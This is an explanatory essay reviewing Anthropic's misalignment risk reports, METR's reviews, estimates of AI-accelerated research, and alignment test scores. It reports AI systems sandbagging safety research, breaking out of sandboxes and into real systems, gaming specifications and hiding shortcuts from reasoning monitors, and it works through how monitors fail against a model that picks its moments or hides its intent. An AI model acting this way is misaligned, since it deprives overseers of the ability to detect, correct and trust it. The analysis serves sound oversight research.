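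Anthropic applies the word "misaligned" to individual computations inside a model. In the definition Mowshowitz quotes, a computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave. The computation must also be able to influence the model's output. It can meet this definition even if nobody can observe it.

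Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists, as with a model that often exaggerates how well its code works. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive or context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment occurs over a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. An example is a model that weakens safety research at every opportunity. Context-dependent misalignment has triggers narrow enough for tests to miss, as with a model that weakens safety research only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Mowshowitz suspects that context-dependent misalignment could be the more dangerous kind.

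For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it exists × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has some hidden flaw, a 10% chance that the flaw would lead to catastrophe if nobody intervened, and a 20% chance that intervention would fail. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. Anthropic uses words where this example has numbers:

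| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

The multiplication is valid only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier events have happened. In the example, a flaw that existed would have escaped every test so far, and the people trying to contain it would be relying on many of the same tests and monitors. If that raised their chance of failure from 20% to 90%, the risk would be about one in 1,100. Mowshowitz makes this objection to Claim 6, arguing that if a model were pervasively misaligned without anyone noticing, Anthropic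 would have to be so wrong about its models that it probably wouldn't have prevented the harm either. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying only that mitigation is "somewhat likely".

### The claim about hidden abilities

Most of the ratings depend on Claim 1, that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic means abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine its efforts to check and control the model. Its evidence is that the models do badly on tests of four such abilities: solving hard problems without writing out their reasoning, keeping a secret out of that reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing the right moments to misbehave.

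Five of the other seven claims rely on this one. Anthropic considers the harm from known misalignment low partly because the misbehaviour it has seen looks like overeagerness to finish a task, with no sign of a concealed plan. It considers unknown misalignment unlikely, whether pervasive or context-dependent, partly because its tests have not found any. It expects to prevent most harm by detecting models' misbehaviour as it happens. These inferences are much weaker if a model can hide what it is doing, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

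Anthropic bases Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", on four weaker findings. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, and "unlikely" given its alignment assessment, a set of tests for misbehaviour. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained the current models. Four findings of that strength could reasonably add up to "very unlikely" if they were independent, but the first two both rely on the assumption that testers would have noticed serious misalignment, so a model able to hide it would undermine both.

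The tests of hidden abilities are also partly circular, because a model that was good at deceiving testers might deliberately do badly on them. Anthropic lists as one limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". The experiments with deliberately misaligned models help with this problem, because the researchers knew what there was to find. The models' misbehaviour was not subtle, which suggests that the company would notice something similar. However, a model that became misaligned without anyone intending it might behave quite differently, and Anthropic became less confident in this evidence after the Hugging Face attack.

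A fault in training gives another reason for doubt. Anthropic's monitors read the models' written reasoning, which helps only if the models haven't learned to write what a grader wants to see. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, describes how some of that reasoning repeatedly leaked to the programs grading the models during training. In the affected batches, the leak reached 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and between 0.2% and 2.7% for other models. Mythos Preview was also noticeably better at hiding forbidden behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. This is evidence against treating written reasoning as a reliable record, though it doesn't prove that the leak was responsible, since a more capable model may hide things better anyway.

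Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, though he doubts the particular evidence for it. He also worries that Anthropic knows in advance what it will measure and may unintentionally shape its models to do well on those measures. Claude raised the same concern in a review of the argument that Anthropic published. Claude may find real errors, but its review can't independently settle whether Claude models are trustworthy.

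### When a clean record is evidence

The absence of observed misconduct is evidence of good behaviour to the extent that observers would have seen misconduct if it had happened. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a model is severely misaligned at 10%. The company then watches it for six months and sees nothing wrong. If observers would notice a misaligned model nine times out of ten, and would never mistake a well-behaved model for a misaligned one, the probability falls to

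(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If they would notice only one misaligned model in ten, the same six months without a report would lower the probability only to 9.1%. The company's record looks the same in both cases, so Anthropic needs Claim 1 to justify assuming a high detection rate.

The detection rate that matters is the one for dangerous models, so a good average rate isn't enough. A harmless model that recognises a test has little to conceal, and Mowshowitz expects evaluation awareness to distort the alignment assessment far more if a model is dangerously misaligned.

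Part of Claim 5 is an argument about catching models in the act. For harm inside the company that staff could reverse, Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to try many times, that many of the attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors its models, that the monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff could then limit the damage. AI systems do most of this monitoring by checking a portion of the models' work, and researchers read the most worrying cases.

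Imagine a monitor that detects 40% of attempts at sabotage. If a model makes ten attempts, and the outcome of each is independent of the others, the chance that all ten escape is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. Even a mediocre monitor becomes powerful when it has ten chances.

The attempts may not be independent, however. Suppose the monitor cannot recognise one in five methods of sabotage at all, but catches half of all attempts that use the other methods. Its average detection rate is still 40%. A model that picks one method at random and uses it ten times now escapes every time with probability

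0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.20

This is more than thirty times the earlier figure. Almost all of it comes from the methods the monitor can't recognise, so further attempts would hardly reduce it.

The figure rises further if the model can choose when to act. If it acts only when the chance of detection is 2%, all ten attempts go undetected with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%. The company might still measure a 40% detection rate in its tests, because its testers stage sabotage in situations that a careful model would avoid. Choosing when to act is one of the hidden abilities that Anthropic says its models lack, so the argument about repeated attempts also depends on Claim 1.

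A model would need to succeed only once to cause some kinds of harm. Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately and focuses on models that copy themselves out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It argues that it would probably stop such models before they caused a catastrophe. Mowshowitz is unconvinced that the company could reliably prevent future models from escaping, and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would turn out well.

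*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* from August describes a milder form of the problem in a group of Claude agents that were searching for training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned. One agent accepted that this was legitimate safety research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones. It wrote this decision in a notebook the agents shared, and other agents did the same. The automated scores stayed normal, and three days passed before someone noticed that progress was slow and read the notebook.

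The episode supports Anthropic's view that its models hide little, since the agent recorded its decision where anyone could read it. But it counts against the assumption that staff would quickly notice models holding back on safety research, because the researchers in this case were watching the scores. Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from this kind of underperformance is "likely to be mitigated", partly because researchers stay involved in the work and sceptical of the models' output.

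### Harm outside the model

Anthropic also has to show that the eight routes cover enough of the danger (Claim 7) and that little risk comes from people or AI systems that make a model misaligned on purpose (Claim 8). It spends about two pages on Claim 7 and less than one on Claim 8, compared with about nine on hidden abilities.

Anthropic defends its list of eight routes to catastrophe largely by saying that it thought carefully about the possibilities and has an answer to each route it found. Mowshowitz accepts that the list is useful but not that it is sufficient. Anthropic has had the chance to prepare for these eight routes, so its answers to them are poor evidence of how it would handle a route it had not foreseen. A fairer test would be to have an outside team devise new routes and see how many the existing protections stop.

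Anthropic considers deliberate misalignment a low risk because it would be hard to insert undetected and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone might introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and accidentally cause much worse harm. For example, an employee might secretly train a model to protect one project from budget cuts, and the model might then learn to mislead managers more generally.

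### The pilot and METR's reviews

Anthropic first attempted such an argument in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) identifies these models as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the work took six months, required information from hundreds of people and covered nine routes to harm. Bowman found that models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them, so the company couldn't simply argue that they were too weak to do harm.

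METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot, and Anthropic (2025) asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic published METR's review and an internal review alongside the pilot.

In early 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6. METR again had access to an unredacted report and other materials. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It found the evidence generally clear, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

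METR's main disagreement was about whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough to catch misbehaviour. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested it might have missed more. METR recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This was reasonable evidence, but it depended on someone noticing and reporting incidents. Anthropic later disclosed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test in January. The company's first search of its records missed the incident,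 which came to light more than six months after it happened. METR's statement was still accurate because the incident occurred in testing, not in public use, but METR had less information about the model's behaviour than it would have wanted.

Anthropic's argument has become clearer since then. The first two claims in its February *Risk Report* (2026) were about prior expectations of the models and about the alignment assessment, whose sensitivity METR doubted. The April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, had separate sections on hidden reasoning and keeping secrets. In August, Anthropic made the absence of strong hidden abilities its first claim and acknowledged how much else depended on it. This improved the safety case because critics can see which experiment would most weaken it.

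Outside scrutiny of the August argument was initially lighter than for Opus 4.6. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October and described their work as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

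The terms of the October review allowed Anthropic to veto its publication or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions. After receiving its feedback, they made minor changes to wording, clarity and some of their methodology, but changed no conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not censor the review. A greater limitation is that reviewers who have only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but can't check whether the monitors work as well as Anthropic believes.

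Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators, and they expected future terms to be different. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but it assessed the company's claims about research speed.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's overall risk rating has risen in small steps. It was "very low, but not fully negligible" in the pilot and "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic warned then that it would have to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low. In August the rating rose to "low".

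Anthropic chose the higher rating in August as a precaution, not because of the eight claims. It still thought that its arguments probably supported "very low", but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain of them. This was sensible, because when a company calculates a tiny risk from a set of assumptions, the chance that the assumptions are wrong can easily be greater than the calculated risk.

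However, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's own ratings rule out a total risk of "very low". The total includes the risk from deliberate misalignment, which Claim 8 rates as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would lean towards "medium", and notes that Anthropic doesn't strictly define any of these terms.

The lack of definitions matters more when ratings are multiplied. For known misalignment, Anthropic rates both the expected harm and the share of harm not prevented as "low". If "low" means one in 10, the product is one in 100, but if it means one in 100, the product is one in 10,000. Two readers could accept every step of the argument and reach estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

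Anthropic's rating commits it publicly to the claim that the risk is higher than it was in the spring, and the company would have to explain a return to "very low". But the rating is almost impossible to prove wrong, because a year with or without a catastrophe would, strictly speaking, be consistent with either "low" or "medium". California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk would also be hard to apply to a word that the company never defined.

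Anthropic could state the risk as a wide range, such as between one in 10,000 and one in 100 over the next six months. A single figure such as 0.03% would look more precise than the evidence allows, because no AI model has caused a catastrophe of this kind and there is no past rate to start from. Anthropic calls the risk "low" and Mowshowitz prefers "medium", but without numbers readers can't tell whether the two disagree about the danger or only about what the words mean.

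## Anthropic's claim about how much AI speeds up its research

Anthropic plans extra protections for when AI doubles the pace of its progress, so a statement about its research speed is also a safety claim. The worry is that models will help build better models, which will help even more, until their abilities grow faster than people can test them or build safeguards. Anthropic warns in the papers for its stock market listing that it "may lose visibility" over parts of this work.

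Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is if the company observes or expects a year of progress to equal two years at the pace it would have kept without much help from AI. For this second test, Anthropic must also compare the new pace with the fastest sustained progress it has made without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

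Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to record critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests for misalignment. These measures can therefore depend on whether the company estimates the speed-up at 1.9 or 2.1.

### The February survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top score on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the tests provided little evidence that it lacked this ability, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

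METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey, whose crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they could all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result.

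Five employees initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Four then said that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic nevertheless counted the missing answer as a no when it wrote in its report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

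Checking only the worrying answers is a problem even if nobody applies any pressure, because it can only change answers from yes to no. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pushed people hard. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the table with the crucial question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge such things well, since its own trials with programmers had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers about AI's effect on people's work.

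Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic asked whether a model could replace a researcher, and AI could greatly speed up research without doing that. For example, models might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. METR thought this could create the same dangers as full automation.

### True but poorly supported

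METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had no other evidence. It relied heavily on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

The survey is poor evidence for the conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. The 16 respondents would have given the same answers whether they each saw a 5% chance or a 45% chance, so the results could easily have looked the same if the conclusion had been false. Public use is better evidence, because somebody would probably have noticed and reported a model that could run a research programme by itself.

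The distinction matters most for the next model. Anthropic could not have known in February what months of public use would show, and it will not know this about a new model when deciding whether to release it. A model used only internally will have no public record. If Anthropic had treated METR's agreement as approval of its method, it could have run the same survey on a more dangerous model and got the same reassuring result.

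METR sent Anthropic its review in April, along with an updated version that accounted for corrections it expected the company to make. The expected corrections included a clear statement that one employee had never answered the question.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its public risk report that month, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

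METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, meant to give early warning, implied a speed-up of 1.97.

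Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was "less than 2" was accurate if the true figure was 1.97. But a reader who saw only that statement might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not guess that the company thought it might already have crossed its own threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any estimate of this kind. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

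METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. So the public version concealed uncertainty about whether the threshold had been crossed, rather than a clear breach.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

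METR based this judgement on a much larger investigation, which it published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

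The investigators saw test scores for released and unreleased models, forecasts of a future model's performance, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and records of how much employees used AI. Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records for their scores.

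Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The qualification matters because progress is easiest to measure on tasks where an answer is plainly right or wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

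### How to calculate a speed-up

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. METR plotted each model's score against time and compared the slope of the trend before and after October 2025:

speed-up = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR estimated that the later trend is 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user's analysis of METR's graph, puts the later trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing 29 by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. At the later rate, Anthropic's models gain in 12 months what would previously have taken them about 23 months.

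Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger than it was. If the usual earlier rate had been 18 points a year rather than 15, the speed-up would be a factor of only 1.6.

METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how the analyst builds the scale, because test scores have no natural unit and the analyst has to assume how task difficulty is distributed. An assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent gains look larger and raises the estimated speed-up, even if the models solve the same tasks. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of scale, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

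| Estimate of the speed-up | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of Anthropic's test scores |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same scores with other choices of method |
| 1.4 | An analysis that includes models from all developers |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) | The judgement of most of METR's team, using evidence the public cannot see |

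METR offers two explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the company has sped up less than it seems. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's models look worse.

None of these figures shows whether the speed-up has reached a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in this investigation and had not seen the unredacted version.

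### What caused the faster progress?

Dividing one slope by another shows how much progress sped up but not why. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would ideally compare two companies that were identical except that only one used AI in its research. METR could only compare one company with its own past, when the company also had fewer staff, less computing power and different training methods.

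A single large jump can also look like a faster trend. If progress continues at 15 points a year but one unusually large model adds an extra eight, the year's total gain is 23 points, about 1.5 times the usual amount, although the underlying pace hasn't changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but thinks the unreleased models rule it out. METR also found that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the data quite well.

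Progress has also accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason through problems step by step. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's own progress did not accelerate until late 2025, and then by a similar amount. The writer suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year or so later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because they were not yet good enough.

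METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. One researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

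On a simple reading of the 80% figure, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI adds another 0.8 times that pace. The company is then progressing twice as fast as it used to, but about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2 / 1.2). Whether the company has met its threshold could depend on which comparison an assessor emphasises.

### Twelve times faster at the desk

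Anthropic employees give a much higher number for their own work. In informal emoji polls in October, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it.

The two numbers may still be compatible. Cotra starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently researchers use that power. Let *c* be the yearly growth that comes from computing power and *m* the yearly growth that comes from better methods. Total growth is then *m* + *c*. If *c* stays the same, doubling the total requires better methods to contribute 2*m* + *c*, which is

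2 + *c*/*m*

times as much as before. When computing power had been contributing between half as much as better methods and the same amount, this comes to 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to between two and three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI has caused.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of progress rises with the square root of researchers' effort, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the effort. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first and later ones take more work.

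Cotra points out that ten is surprisingly close to the twelve from the poll. But the poll was very rough, and small changes to the assumptions would greatly change the calculation's result, so the match only weakly supports either figure. The calculation is more useful for explaining why Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress and not the productivity of its staff. If Cotra is roughly right, employees could become two or even three times as productive and the company would still be well short of the threshold.

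### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

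The explanation is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help its competitors do the same. If faster progress is dangerous, publishing the method could increase the danger. It would also cost Anthropic money. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the details were commercially sensitive and that removing them made METR's work harder to check. But the strongest evidence about a speed-up will often be the most useful to a competitor, so the same reason for secrecy will apply each time the question comes up.

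METR's contract allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. This includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, its analysis of what might slow progress down, and the forecasts for future models. METR warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might disagree.

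Outsiders can still redraw METR's graph with other trend lines, as dprkay did with help from Claude Opus 5.5. According to nostalgebraist, the bend in Anthropic's trend also appears in Epoch AI's public index, so outsiders don't have to trust Anthropic's figures to see that its models began improving faster. But the policy's threshold also requires AI to be the main cause, and outsiders can't test the claim that it now is. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement on that question "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

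### A threshold met by expectation

Five days after METR published, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. The statement was a paragraph in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Zinner traces the paragraph through three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and admitted that it had missed such an acceleration in the past. By 10 November, it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current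 ones.

The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the card covers one model and the filing covers how the company expects its research to progress.

A company has good reason to act on a forecast, because if it waited for proof, it would always add its protections late. Anthropic calls test scores "lagging indicators". By the time a new model's score shows a faster trend, the research behind it is already over. Anthropic also made the determination just before selling shares to the public, when admitting to a safety problem could have cost it money, although investors might equally see faster research as good news.

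Still, readers have even less evidence for this claim than for the earlier ones. METR could compare the August statement with scores and internal measures that already existed, and publish a figure of 1.97. The November determination depends on forecasts that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. The company hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it, so no later result could show that its expectation was wrong.

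## Alignment test scores and incidents outside the test

Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe relies partly on alignment tests, which are meant to detect misbehaviour. Claude models' scores on some of these tests improved sharply in 2026. But that year, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability, and Anthropic says its alignment tests had given it no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

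An alignment test begins with an invented situation that tempts a model to misbehave. For example, researchers might ask a model to repair a program and leave a colleague's password where the model will find it, although the model has no permission to use the password. In Anthropic's usual method, a second AI system plays the people and computers the model deals with, making up their replies as the work goes on. Another AI system then reads the record and flags bad actions. The researchers repeat this many times, and the score is the share of runs in which the model did something bad.

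Other tests measure how often models cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings, five of which involved no programming, where a model could score highly by doing something the designers had not intended. Every model tested did this at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most and Claude models least.

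### From 39% to 3.1%

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did far better than Mythos 5 on one alignment test. Anthropic put the models in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the software running in it, and deliberately weakened the barriers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

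However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of the model before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases this version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a careful model might do so and then act as it would have anyway. But the testers saw very little of how the model behaves when it doesn't consider the possibility.

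Let *r* be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, *s* the rate of bad actions in those scenarios, and *t* the rate in all the others. The test score is then

*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *t*

The 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, so combining them is only an illustration. If suspicion makes no difference to Mythos 5.2, *s* and *t* are both 3.1%. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, *t* is 0.031 / 0.04, or about 78%. The same score therefore fits both a model that nearly always behaves well and one that misbehaves most of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. Users mostly aren't testing the model, so *t* is the rate that matters to them.

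If neither model misbehaves when it suspects a test and both misbehave 78% of the time otherwise, Mythos 5 would score 39% by suspecting a test in about half the scenarios. But if it suspected a test nearly as often as Mythos 5.2 did, test recognition is a poor explanation of the improvement. Comparing two models' scores therefore requires knowing how often each model suspected a test in those same scenarios.

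### Better training or recognition of the test?

There are good reasons to think training improved. Anthropic has repaired or removed training tasks that rewarded bad behaviour. It has also added impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting that it can't finish them.

Anthropic also tested the effect of such tasks by continuing the training of a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider set of them. It then measured biased reasoning, in which a model distorts the evidence to justify carrying on. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the version with the extra tasks averaged 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The extra training probably caused much of the difference. But Anthropic measured both versions in simulated situations, so the model could have improved everywhere or only in situations that look like tests.

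To tell these apart, researchers could run versions of the model with and without the extra training through the same scenarios, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. If the extra training cuts bad actions by a similar amount either way, it has improved the model's behaviour. If it cuts them only when the signs are present, the model has mainly learned to be careful when it appears to be in a test.

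It is hard to make a scenario that a model doesn't suspect is a test. Invented emails are written by an AI and tend to read that way. Researchers could instead use recordings of real work, stop each one just before a point where the model might misbehave, and let the model continue. They could also look for the pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies suspicion of a test, and weaken it while the model works. If the model then misbehaved more often, and weakening an unrelated pattern had no such effect, that would suggest that suspicion had been reducing its misbehavior.

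Suspicion that a scenario is artificial can raise or lower a model's score. A model that thinks someone is checking its ethics has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks it is in a game or simulation may decide that its actions don't matter and behave worse. "Evaluation awareness" covers both reactions, so a high rate of it doesn't by itself show whether the score is too high or too low.

### When training hides the evidence

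Google has measured a case in which training improved an indicator, the model's written reasoning, while the model's behaviour got worse. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring such reasoning a promising form of oversight, but warned that it may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty that Google intended for shortcuts, or ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of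 shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the 26% rise in signs of cheating means 26% more shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and didn't mention 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

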